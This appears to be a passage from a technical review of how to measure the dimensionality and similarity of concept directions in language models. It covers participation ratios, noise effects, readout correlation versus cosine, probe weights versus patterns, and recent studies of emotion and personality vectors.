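Del Giudice discusses the same choice for correlation and covariance matrices, and considers standardising the only reasonable option when scales are arbitrary. The length of a logistic-regression weight vector is largely arbitrary because it depends on how strongly the training penalises large weights. The length of a difference in means is more meaningful because it is the distance between the class means, but a measure that includes it no longer depends only on the angles. *From Stories to Features* normalises its vectors first. Herrmann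 and colleagues' definition has no normalising step.

**Subtracting the mean.** In the eight-vector example, the mean of the vectors lies along the first axis. Subtracting it from each vector removes the eigenvalue of 4.5 and leaves seven of 0.5, so the participation ratio rises from 2.9 to 7. This is reasonable for measuring how the directions differ from one another, but it hides what they have in common.

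Centring also makes the result depend on which end of each concept the researcher treats as positive. If the researcher reverses four of the eight directions, for example by measuring "cold versus warm" instead of "warm versus cold", the eigenvalues before centring stay the same. But subtracting the new mean removes only one of the eigenvalues of 0.5, so the participation ratio after centring is 2.6 instead of 7. Leaving the mean in is therefore safer for concepts with two opposite poles.

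Effective dimension depends on the list of concepts as well as on the model. Eight perpendicular directions have a participation ratio of 8. Adding seven synonyms for the first concept, all with the same direction as the first, changes the eigenvalues to one 8 and seven 1s. The participation ratio falls to 3.2, even though the span has not changed. A list with many words for kindness will therefore tend to score lower than a more varied one. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) similarly proves that deleting a row from a matrix can raise its stable rank, although it cannot raise the algebraic rank.

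### Estimation noise adds false dimensions

Random error lowers the cosines between directions, so it raises their effective dimension. If every direction has reliability r and the errors are independent, a true cosine of ρ becomes rρ, and the participation ratio becomes

k / (1 + (k − 1)r²ρ²)

With eight directions, a true cosine of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.5, the measured effective dimension is 5.6 instead of 2.9. For a very large set, it approaches 16 instead of 4.

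Noise alone can produce the eight-vector example. If someone measures a single direction eight times with a reliability of 0.5, the estimates have pairwise cosines of about 0.5 and a participation ratio of about 2.9, although the true value is 1. A shared reference set can instead lower the participation ratio. Eight unrelated concepts, each contrasted with the same neutral text, can also have pairwise cosines of about 0.5, which gives a ratio of about 2.9 when the concepts themselves would have a ratio of 8. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so no measure based on them can distinguish the two. Herrmann and colleagues similarly warn that a shared prompt template could by itself lower the effective dimension of their persona directions.

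One remedy is to correct each cosine for unreliability, as described earlier, before computing the eigenvalues. Del Giudice says the equivalent correction for correlations can be useful when the question is about the underlying constructs, but that the result then describes a hypothetical case without measurement error, not the actual data. The corrected table may also have negative eigenvalues, which a table of cosines between actual vectors never has. Del Giudice's software replaces such a table with the nearest valid one.

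### Which eigenvalues exceed the noise?

Another approach is to count only the eigenvalues that are too large to come from noise. The Marčenko–Pastur law, a result from random-matrix theory, gives the range in which the eigenvalues of a large matrix of independent noise should fall. If noise makes up a share s of each unit vector's squared length, the eigenvalues it produces lie approximately between

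s(1 − √(k/d))² and s(1 + √(k/d))²

For 1,036 purely random directions in 4,096 dimensions (s = 1), this range is 0.25 to 2.26, so an eigenvalue of 2 would be unremarkable even though it is twice the average.

For the eight noisy measurements of one direction, with s = 0.5 and d = 4096, the upper limit is 0.55. The first eigenvalue, about 4.5, is above the limit and the other seven, each about 0.5, are below it, so the threshold correctly finds one dimension. The law is only approximate for a set as small as eight. If split-half tests had shown almost no noise, the limit would be close to 0 and all eight eigenvalues would count as dimensions. The threshold therefore requires a separate estimate of the noise.

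Kritchman and Nadler (2008) developed a more formal version, which tests in turn whether each of the largest eigenvalues comes from signal or noise. Methods like this can miss a real dimension if its eigenvalue is too small to stand out, and can count false ones when the noise is uneven. The simple formula assumes that the noise has equal variance in every coordinate, but errors in probe directions are generally larger along the directions in which activations vary most.

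Shuffling the labels avoids that assumption because it breaks the connection between activations and labels but preserves the uneven variance of the activations. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues used this method in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) to study arithmetic concepts, such as the digits of a sum, in three language models. For each concept, they computed the mean activation for every value, subtracted the overall mean and weighted the results by the number of examples. They then took the singular values of the stacked vectors and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with shuffled labels. They kept only the directions whose singular values exceeded the 99th percentile of the corresponding shuffled ones. They used the Marčenko–Pastur law only to check what was left outside the chosen subspace.

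### A probe with C classes spans at most C − 1 dimensions

So far each concept has had one direction. A probe that distinguishes C classes, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, has a weight vector for each class. For an activation x, it computes the scores w₁·x to w_C·x, adds a constant to each, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class c = exp(score of c) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

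Adding the same vector u to all C weight vectors adds u·x to every score. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between the weight vectors. Subtracting their average from each one leaves C vectors that sum to zero, and these span at most C − 1 dimensions. A probe for ten digits has at most nine dimensions, and a two-class probe has one, which is why two-class logistic regression needs only one weight vector.

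Skipping the subtraction can add a meaningless dimension. Plain gradient descent on the softmax loss never changes the average weight vector, because the updates to the C vectors sum to zero. If training begins from random weights, the average keeps its random initial value.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) build this bound into their method in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They subtract the average from the weights of each classification probe, then use the leading C − 1 singular vectors as the concept's subspace. For a numerical concept, such as a word's log-probability, they use the single direction of a linear regression.

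The same upper bound applies to class means after one subtracts the overall mean, including the weighted version that Kumar and colleagues use, but the classes may need fewer dimensions. If the mean activations for "small", "medium" and "large" lie on a straight line, the three classes need one dimension rather than two. Keeping C − 1 dimensions would then include at least one that is mostly noise.

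### Principal angles between subspaces

Principal angles describe how much two concepts overlap when each occupies a subspace instead of a single direction, since one cosine is then not enough. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace, until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

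To compute the principal angles between two subspaces, we take perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace and make them the columns of matrices A and B. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. For example, suppose one plane contains the x and y axes, and another contains the x axis but tilts 60 degrees away from the y axis. The cosines are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The planes share one direction, and their other directions partly align. The mean squared cosine, here (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, summarises the overlap in one number.

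The smallest principal angle between two subspaces tends to shrink as the subspaces get larger, even when they are unrelated. In 4,096 dimensions, it is about 85 degrees for two random nine-dimensional subspaces and about 72 degrees for two random hundred-dimensional ones. A comparison therefore needs random subspaces of the same sizes as its baseline.

Kumar and colleagues compared each pair of concepts with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. They counted an overlap only if the smallest angle between the two concepts was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile of the random angles, with a correction for the number of tests. On activations without preprocessing, 78% to 91% of concept pairs met this standard. Much of this overlap is expected because many of the concepts determine one another. For example, in a multiplication, the product of the two units digits determines the last digit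 of the answer. The smallest angle also measures only the closest pair of directions, so two concepts can meet the standard even if most of their dimensions are unrelated.

### Three quantities called the participation ratio

The same formula can describe a single vector, a set of directions or a model's activations, and the results are not comparable.

For a single vector v, the formula uses its squared coordinates:

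(Σ vᵢ²)² / Σ vᵢ⁴

This measure ranges from 1, when only one coordinate is nonzero, to d, when all coordinates are equally large. It measures how many coordinates contribute to the vector, although the vector itself is one-dimensional. *From Stories to Features* reports medians in the hundreds for its concept directions in the middle layers. A random direction with normally distributed coordinates would score about d/3, or roughly 1,370 for d = 4096, so the measured directions are concentrated in fewer coordinates. But rotating the residual stream can change the result completely, and it need not change the model's behaviour.

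For a set of directions, the formula uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Rotating the whole set doesn't change these eigenvalues because it preserves the angles between directions. The value of 10.3 for the 1,036 concepts was calculated this way.

For activations, the participation ratio is calculated from the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix and measures how evenly the activations vary across dimensions. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight copies of a small model with d = 768, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. In the early layers, the participation ratio was 98 to 107 for the five that trained successfully and 30 to 46 for the three that did not. These values are weak evidence about the dimension of any set of concept directions, because a researcher could fit ten similar directions or ten perpendicular ones to the same activations.

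The participation ratio of activations also depends heavily on sample size. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, a sample of 100 would give a value of only about 98. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, propose an estimator that corrects for this bias. They report that its results do not depend on sample size for several kinds of brain recordings and for activations in a large language model. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, also measure the dimension of activations, but apply Roy and Vetterli's entropy formula to unsquared singular values. They divide the result by the largest value possible for the size of the matrix, which makes models of different widths easier to compare but does not remove the effect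 of sample size.

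## Does the angle between two probes depend on how it is measured?

The cosine between two probes' weight vectors can change from 0 to 0.6 when we change the coordinates of the activations, even if each probe's score for every example stays the same. The correlation between the probes' scores depends on the data but not on the coordinates.

### Changing coordinates without changing predictions

Suppose two probes have the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. If we double the second coordinate of every activation, the probes need the weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) to give the same scores, and their cosine becomes 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

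Differences in means change in the opposite way. If two of them are (1, 1) and (1, −1), doubling the second coordinate makes them (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their cosine changes from 0 to −0.6.

An invertible matrix A turns an activation x into Ax and a difference in means v into Av. To keep the score wᵀx the same, a weight vector w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that weights and differences in means are different kinds of object, although software stores both as lists of d numbers. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines in general. Comparing a probe's weights with a steering vector by cosine therefore assumes that angles are meaningful in the chosen coordinates.

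There is some reason to assume that angles in the residual stream are meaningful. Most current models divide each activation by its size before passing it to a layer. Rotating the activation preserves that size but doubling one coordinate does not, so we can't stretch the residual stream arbitrarily and expect to keep the model's behaviour by adjusting its weights. Angles are less meaningful inside an attention head, which compares vectors called queries and keys through their inner products. Yao and colleagues point out that we can offset almost any invertible change to the queries with a matching change to the keys, so the cosine between two keys can change while the model's outputs stay the same.

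Researchers often standardise activations before fitting a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This changes the coordinates, so they need to divide each probe weight by the same standard deviation before comparing it with weights fitted to raw activations. Leask and Al Moubayed avoid the dependence on coordinates by writing a probe direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 activations. They found that some probes transferred poorly from a base model to its fine-tuned version partly because of simple transformations of the activations.

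### The correlation between readouts

A probe's readout is the score wᵀx that it gives an activation. If the activations in a dataset have covariance matrix Σ, the readouts of two probes w and v have the correlation

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

A change of coordinates turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, which exactly cancels the changes in the weights. For example, suppose an activation has two features with variance 1 and covariance 0.8:

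| Weight vectors | Cosine | Readout correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) | −0.62 | 0 |

The probes in the first row use separate features, but their scores are correlated because the features are. In the second row, one probe uses the first feature and the other uses the second feature minus the part the first feature predicts. This removes the correlation between the scores but makes the angle between the weight vectors greater than 90 degrees.

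After whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the activations a variance of 1 in every direction, the cosine between two probes' weight vectors equals their readout correlation. Whitening multiplies each activation by Σ^(−1/2) and each weight vector by Σ^(1/2).

The readout correlation predicts how well a probe will work on new data much better than the ordinary cosine does. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and on examples of lying, then tested each probe on the other datasets. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The readout correlation between each probe and one trained on the test domain, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with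 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended this to three models and three groups of tasks. The readout correlation explained at least 93% of the variance in all eight conditions, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%.

They also explained the pattern mathematically. Let s be the distance between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class. If those scores are normally distributed, AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are also balanced and the best possible probe separates them very well, the readout correlation with that best probe is about s/√(4 + s²). The correlation is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76 at s = 1, rising to 0.71 and 0.92 at s = 2. Both curves flatten as s grows,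 so AUROC plotted against the correlation is nearly a straight line.

The result is weaker when the reference direction is a difference in means, which lowered the share of variance explained from 98% to 79%. The method also needs labelled data from the new task to train the reference probe. Such data could be used to measure the AUROC directly, so the method is more useful for explaining why probes transfer than as a substitute for testing whether they do.

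A high readout correlation doesn't show that a model represents two concepts together, because the concepts may occur together in the dataset. The scores in the first row of the table would be uncorrelated on data where the two features varied independently.

### Weights and patterns

The discriminant weights, which Marks and Tegmark showed to be the limit of logistic regression when both classes have the same covariance, are Σ⁻¹δ. Here δ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance within each class. These weights maximise the squared distance between the average scores of the two classes, relative to the variance of the scores within a class:

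(wᵀδ)² / wᵀΣw

We can see why by whitening, which turns the difference in means into q = Σ^(−1/2)δ and the weights into u = Σ^(1/2)w. The ratio becomes (uᵀq)² / uᵀu, which is largest when u points along q. Taking u = q and converting back to the original coordinates gives w = Σ^(−1/2)q = Σ⁻¹δ.

For example, suppose the two features have a within-class covariance of 0.8, and concept A shifts only the first feature while concept B shifts only the second. The differences in means are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. The discriminant weights point along (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), with a cosine of −0.98. The readouts from these weights have a within-class correlation of −0.8. All three values correctly describe the same two concepts, but reporting only the first could make the concepts look unrelated, and reporting only the second could make them look nearly opposite.

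Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers against using weights to infer where a signal is. Their simplest example has the same geometry as the earlier truth and tone example. A channel that records only a distractor, such as a heartbeat, gets as much weight as the channel that records the signal plus the distractor.

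In another example, the class means differ by (3, 0), but the best weights point along (1, 2) because the noise in the two channels is correlated. The second channel contains no information about the class by itself, yet it gets twice the weight of the first. Using it raises the correlation between the score and the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues recommend converting a probe's weights into a pattern, which describes how the activations change with the signal. For a single probe with weights w, the pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance of all the data. In the second example, the pattern points along (1, 0), which correctly assigns the signal to the first channel. For discriminant weights, the pattern always points along the difference in means, because multiplying by Σ cancels the Σ⁻¹ in the weights.

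The same distinction applies to language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the correct answer when copied into a prompt without such reasoning. They built their steering directions from the class means because the probe weights did not generally point along the difference between the classes.

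However, weights sometimes describe a concept better than patterns do. In the earlier example of two concepts that usually appeared together, the model stored A along (1, 0), but the difference in means pointed along (1, 0.6). Multiplying that difference by the inverse covariance of the data gives (1, 0) again. Weights can therefore leave out correlated concepts that patterns include, but they also contain corrections for unrelated noise.

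### Collinear features make weights unstable

Weights are hard to estimate along directions in which the activations barely vary. In the two-feature example, the variance is 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). In ordinary linear regression, the error variance of the weights is inversely proportional to these values, so it is nine times as large along (1, −1) as along (1, 1). If the covariance were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the ratio would be 199. The predictions would hardly be less accurate, because the activations vary so little along (1, −1).

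With fewer examples than dimensions, the activations have no variance in some directions, so the data don't determine the weights there. When a logistic regression probe can separate the classes perfectly, its weights can also grow without limit, because scaling them up always makes its correct predictions more confident.

Ridge regularisation addresses both problems by adding a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. For discriminant weights, it replaces Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + λI)⁻¹, where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The penalty matters most along directions of low variance. For concepts A and B above, it has a large effect on the cosine:

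| λ | Direction for A | Direction for B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | (−0.8, 1) | −0.98 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | (−0.4, 1) | −0.69 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | (−0.07, 1) | −0.14 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

With a very strong penalty, the weights point along the difference in means. Regularised logistic regression has the same limit when the classes are balanced. Cosines between probe weights are therefore hard to interpret without knowing λ, especially if the researcher chose a different value for each concept.

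The penalty also makes the probe's predictions depend on the coordinates, because it favours features with large coordinates, as in Holstege and colleagues' simulation. Whitening the activations first removes that advantage but requires a good estimate of Σ⁻¹, which depends heavily on the directions with the least variance. The readout correlation is easier to estimate because it uses Σ itself, to which those directions contribute little.

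In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a well-chosen penalty stabilises probe directions. For each of 18 combinations of model and dataset, they refitted the probes 20 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the examples. They averaged the cosines between the resulting directions over all layers. The median was 0.90 when they tuned the penalty for accuracy on separate examples and 0.81 when they set it in advance. The reduced training sets overlap by about 80%, which inflates both figures.

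Differences in means were even more stable on average across layers. But in the study's wider set of 36 combinations, they were about 4 percentage points less accurate than the tuned probes at the best layer.

### Regression and SVD directions for personality

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) compared two ways of finding directions for the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a score on each trait. They then prompted the model with descriptions of the characters and recorded its activations.

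In one study, researchers averaged the activations of characters with the same score for each trait and used linear regression to predict the score from these averages. They also applied singular-value decomposition (SVD), which finds the direction of greatest variation without using the scores. At layer 18, the regression directions for different traits had low inner products with one another. Directions for the same trait were reasonably similar whether the activations came from the prompt, its last token or the response. The SVD directions were nearly perpendicular to the regression directions at the last token, and the SVD directions for different traits tended to align with one another.

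Frising and Balcells suggest that the direction of greatest variation contains no information about the traits, but the cosines alone are weak evidence for this. Regression weights tend to be small along directions of high variance, because a small weight there has a large effect on the score. A direction can therefore be nearly perpendicular to a probe's weights and still have a readout that correlates with the trait. Correlating the SVD readouts with the trait scores would be a more direct test.

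The low inner products between regression directions don't show that the model represents the five traits independently, because perpendicular weight vectors can have strongly correlated readouts. Each regression also had to estimate 8,192 weights from at most 41 averaged activations, since ten five-point questions per trait give at most 41 different scores. Many different weight vectors would fit such data exactly. The directions separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait, so they contained useful information, but their angles are less certain.

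### A chance baseline that uses the covariance

The earlier chance value of 1/√d for the standard deviation of a cosine assumes that random directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Suppose instead that we draw two directions u and v from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same covariance as the activations. If that covariance has eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d, the inner product u·v has mean 0 and variance Σλᵢ², and each direction has an average squared length of Σλᵢ. The standard deviation of their cosine is therefore approximately

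√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ = 1/√(participation ratio of the activations)

If the variance is equal in all d dimensions, the participation ratio is d and the standard deviation of a chance cosine is again 1/√d. But a single dominant direction can greatly reduce the participation ratio. In 8,192 dimensions, if one direction holds 10% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly, the ratio is only 99, and the standard deviation is about 0.10 instead of 0.011.

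Real activations can be this uneven. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an effective dimension below 100 for activations in an 8,192-dimensional residual stream. If that figure is a participation ratio, cosines that arise by chance have a standard deviation above 0.10.

This baseline is appropriate for differences in means because, if we split texts into two groups at random, the covariance of the difference between their mean activations is proportional to that of the activations. In Qwen3-8B, the median cosine between warmth and other concepts was 0.163, which is ten standard deviations above zero by the 1/√d baseline. If the activations had a participation ratio of 40, it would be only about one standard deviation above zero by this baseline. The cosine of 0.943 between warmth and empathy would still be about six standard deviations above zero.

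Probe weights need a different baseline. Discriminant weights multiply the random difference in means by Σ⁻¹, so the covariance of their errors is proportional to Σ⁻¹, and the errors are largest in the directions where the activations vary least. Researchers can estimate this baseline without deriving a formula by refitting the probes on shuffled labels, much as Kumar and colleagues did with class means.

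### The causal inner product

We can also use a model's output layer to choose the geometry. This layer has an unembedding vector for each token, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of its unembedding vector with the final activation. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, we can transform all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix A, and the final activations by A⁻ᵀ, without changing any output probability. The probabilities alone therefore don't determine which angles between unembedding vectors are meaningful.

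Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, formalised concepts using pairs of words that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen". Their causal inner product is designed to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. For example, one can change a word from male to female without changing its language, or from English to French without changing its gender. For two unembedding directions u and v, the inner product is

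uᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is now the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. Using it is equivalent to whitening those vectors and then taking the ordinary inner product. The reasoning resembles that for readout correlation, with the vocabulary as the dataset. If the readouts for gender and language are uncorrelated across all tokens, their unembedding directions are perpendicular under this inner product.

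This depends on the assumption that concepts which can vary independently are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Yao and colleagues also cite an objection by Golechha and others, who argue that directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly perpendicular and that whitening can make them more so. Finding perpendicular concepts after whitening is therefore not strong evidence that the model learned to separate them.

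### Testing the causal inner product across languages

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether this geometry helps transfer concept vectors between languages. The baseline finds the rotation that best aligns the activations for two languages, applies it to a concept vector from the first language, and measures the cosine between the result and the corresponding vector from the second. The causal version whitens each language's vectors using that language's unembedding covariance before finding the rotation.

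The matched-spectrum control keeps the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices but replaces the eigenvectors with random ones. It therefore dampens and amplifies directions by the same amounts as real whitening, but the directions are arbitrary.

| Method | Cases where it beat the baseline | Mean change in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real covariance | 50.3% | +0.0009 |
| Random eigenvectors | 51.0% | +0.0010 |

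The two methods did not differ significantly across 68 combinations of 17 models and four language pairs (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from spectral regularisation (the general dampening of high-variance directions) rather than from the particular directions in the unembedding covariance.

This is good evidence against the claim that causal whitening substantially improves this kind of transfer. But neither method improved much on the baseline, so a small advantage for the real directions would have been hard to detect. The experiment also didn't test the central claim about the causal inner product, that concepts which can vary independently are perpendicular within a single model and language. It isn't evidence against the readout correlation either, because that uses the covariance of activations rather than of unembedding vectors.

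Acharya and colleagues may also have used the wrong transformation. If we whiten unembedding vectors by multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2), we have to multiply activations by Σ^(1/2) to preserve the model's outputs. They extracted concept vectors from final-layer activations, but their transfer formula begins by multiplying the concept vector by Σ^(−1/2). If they used those activation vectors in the transfer test, they applied the transformation for unembedding vectors to activations, and the result would provide little evidence about the causal inner product for activations.

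## How many dimensions do measured sets of concept directions span?

Recent studies have measured sets of eight to 1,036 concept directions. The participation ratios of these sets, reported or implied, range from about 2 to 11. The studies used different concepts and processed their vectors differently, so these values do not estimate the same quantity.

### The largest set: 1,036 concept pairs

*From Stories to Features* contrasts each concept with a named opposite, such as compassion with cruelty. Two language models wrote the stories in five languages and ten genres, working from a one- or two-sentence description of each contrast. The researchers averaged each story's activations over all tokens after the first 50, then took the difference in means.

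The participation ratio of 10.3 mentioned earlier is for Qwen3-8B at layer 25, with every direction scaled to length 1. The study also reports how much of the total squared length the largest axes hold:

| Number of axes | Share of total squared length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 46 | 90% |

The stable rank is 1/0.238, or about 4.2. Three standard measures thus give 4.2, 10.3 and 46 for the same vectors. Each axis after the sixth holds less than 2.5%, so the top ten axes together hold less than 74%.

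The large first axis only partly explains the low participation ratio. Projecting it out of every vector, without rescaling them, would raise the ratio from 10.3 to about 14.

A participation ratio of 10.3 for this many unit vectors implies a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.31, or 20 times the value for random directions. The mean cosine is much lower, about 0.07 for random groups of these concepts at layer 21, because positive and negative cosines cancel. Reporting only the mean could therefore make the set look almost independent.

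### Six axes that recur in three models

The researchers named the six largest axes, which they call modes, after the concept pairs that align with them most strongly. These are the shares in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 22:

| Axis | Share | Example pair and its cosine with the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 22.8% | Earning trust versus breaking trust (0.90) |
| Order and boundaries | 12.6% | Protocols versus improvisation (0.81) |
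| Authenticity | 10.0% | Authenticity versus inauthenticity (0.76) |
| Self-expansion | 6.2% | Seeking influence versus avoiding it (0.74) |
| Epistemic humility | 5.8% | Noting uncertainty versus claiming certainty (0.70) |
| Traditionalism | 3.7% | Conformity versus independence (0.64) |

The same six axes appeared in the same order in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Because the three models have different internal coordinates, the researchers compared the axes indirectly, by how strongly each of the 1,036 concepts aligned with each one. These alignments had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between models.

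This is good evidence that the axes are not specific to one model. But all three models processed the same stories, so the axes could still come from how those stories present the concepts.

The names of the axes are less certain than their shares. To check the first axis, labeled valence, the researchers computed a direction from Amazon product reviews by subtracting the mean activation for one-star reviews from the mean for five-star reviews. In the middle layers, this direction had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of all the concept directions, so only about 9% of its squared length lies along that average. The average closely tracks the first axis. The first axis is therefore related to positive sentiment, but it may have more to do with good and bad conduct, since its strongest examples include trust, collaboration and exploitation.

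The median concept direction has about two thirds of its squared length in the six shared axes. The remaining third is a component of length 0.58, so a large part of a typical direction lies outside these axes.

### Similar directions can still be distinct

The warmth direction has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy and 0.887 with emotional availability versus withdrawal. Its cosines with other concepts fall gradually, with no gap that would mark the edge of a cluster.

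To test whether such neighbours were one direction measured twice, the researchers compared the separation between concepts with the error in each direction, both expressed as the sine of an angle. Warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, so their separation is √(1 − 0.943²), or 0.33. A typical direction in the study has a split-half cosine of about 0.995, which implies a cosine of 0.9975 between estimates from two full-sized samples. The sine of that angle is 0.07, so a separation of 0.33 would be nearly five times the error.

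The ratio noted earlier exceeded 2.4 for every concept in all three models. The researchers took each neighbour's direction from a different half of the stories, so shared noise could not make the two directions look closer. The set therefore contains 1,036 distinguishable directions, even though a few axes account for most of their squared length.

The study could make such fine distinctions because it used so many stories. We can estimate what smaller samples would have done to the participation ratio by putting the study's agreement figures for each sample size, given earlier, into the formula for noisy directions:

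| Stories per side | Expected participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 8 | 45–64 |
| 128 | About 12 |
| 500 or more | About 10 |

These estimates assume that the errors in different directions are unrelated. Real errors overlap somewhat, so they would raise the participation ratio by less than estimated. Even so, a study with 8 stories per side could easily report several times the true number of dimensions.

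The noise also depends on the concept. Directions converged more slowly when the stories for the two sides of a contrast used similar words. In Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation between this similarity in vocabulary and the agreement between separately sampled directions was about −0.65. Contrasts based on classical moral dilemmas were among the slowest to converge, and those based on leadership styles were among the fastest. With small samples, a list of moral dilemmas would therefore tend to look higher-dimensional than a list of leadership styles, even if their true dimensions were equal.

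### The 171 emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they took the mean activation over stories about it, subtracted the mean for all emotions, and applied the neutral-text cleaning described earlier. They then used principal component analysis to find the axes along which the emotions differed most.

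At a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, the first axis explained about 27% of the variance and the second about 14%. The first corresponded to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second to arousal (how activated or subdued it is). Across 45 emotions with human ratings, the first axis correlated with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* repeated the procedure on the version of Gemma-2-27B without chat training, using a new set of 205,200 stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. At layer 31 of 46, the first three axes accounted for 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance, and the first two correlated at 0.72 and 0.67 with the human ratings.

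Neither set of figures includes a participation ratio, but the variance shares put limits on it. The participation ratio equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In Gemma, the first three squared shares add up to 0.103. The other 48% of the variance adds least to this sum when spread evenly over all the remaining axes, and most when concentrated in axes as large as the third, so the participation ratio is between 6.3 and 9.6. The same reasoning gives about 6 to 11 for Claude.

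The effective dimension also varies by layer for the same emotions and stories. In Gemma, the first axis accounted for 43% of the variance at layer 10, about 27% across layers 27 to 34, and about 42% at the last layer. A share of 43% limits the participation ratio to at most 5.4, below the minimum at layer 31.

### How stable are the emotion axes?

The replication study does not report the arousal result as replicated, even though its correlation of 0.67 is close to the original 0.66. The correlation appeared only in the later layers and only with all 171 emotions. With only the 45 emotions that have human ratings, arousal no longer aligned with the second axis.

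This instability is unsurprising because the second and third axes hold similar shares of the variance. When two eigenvalues are close, small changes to the data can rotate their axes within the plane they share. At layer 31, the best combination of the two axes had a correlation of 0.75 with arousal. Rotating the axes within this plane barely changes the eigenvalues, so the effective dimension can stay stable even when the labels given to the axes change.

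Much of the geometry was present before the model did any processing. The replication also built emotion vectors from the model's fixed token embeddings, averaged over the words of each story. The first two axes of these vectors held 23.1% and 14.5% of the variance, close to the shares at layer 31. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. The valence correlation was 0.48, but the arousal correlation was only 0.18. The low dimension therefore partly reflects the stories' word choice, while the arousal axis depends mainly on later processing.

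The study also compared the cosines between emotion vectors with the correlations between the vectors' scores on natural text. These two measures of similarity can differ widely, as the previous section explained, but across all 14,535 pairs of emotions they had a correlation of 0.907. This suggests that the overlap between emotion vectors is not just a result of the coordinates or the synthetic stories. However, the text came from the documents that activated each vector most strongly, so it was not a random sample.

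### Other emotion replications

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted the same 171 emotions from two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through both models. They reported correlations with human ratings but no variance shares.

The first axis correlated with valence in all four combinations of model and stories, with peaks between 0.72 and 0.83. The second axis's correlation with arousal depended much more on which model had written the stories. It never exceeded 0.21 in either model with the Apertus stories, but rose above 0.4 in both with the Gemma stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the Gemma stories may vary more in emotional intensity, although they did not test this.

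The leading axis can also change abruptly from one layer to the next. In Gemma-4-E4B, using stories the model wrote, the correlation between the first axis and valence fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. Yet the arrangement of the emotions remained similar across all layers, with similarity scores of at least 0.73, where 1 means identical. The model may therefore have kept the information about valence while some other difference became the largest source of variation.

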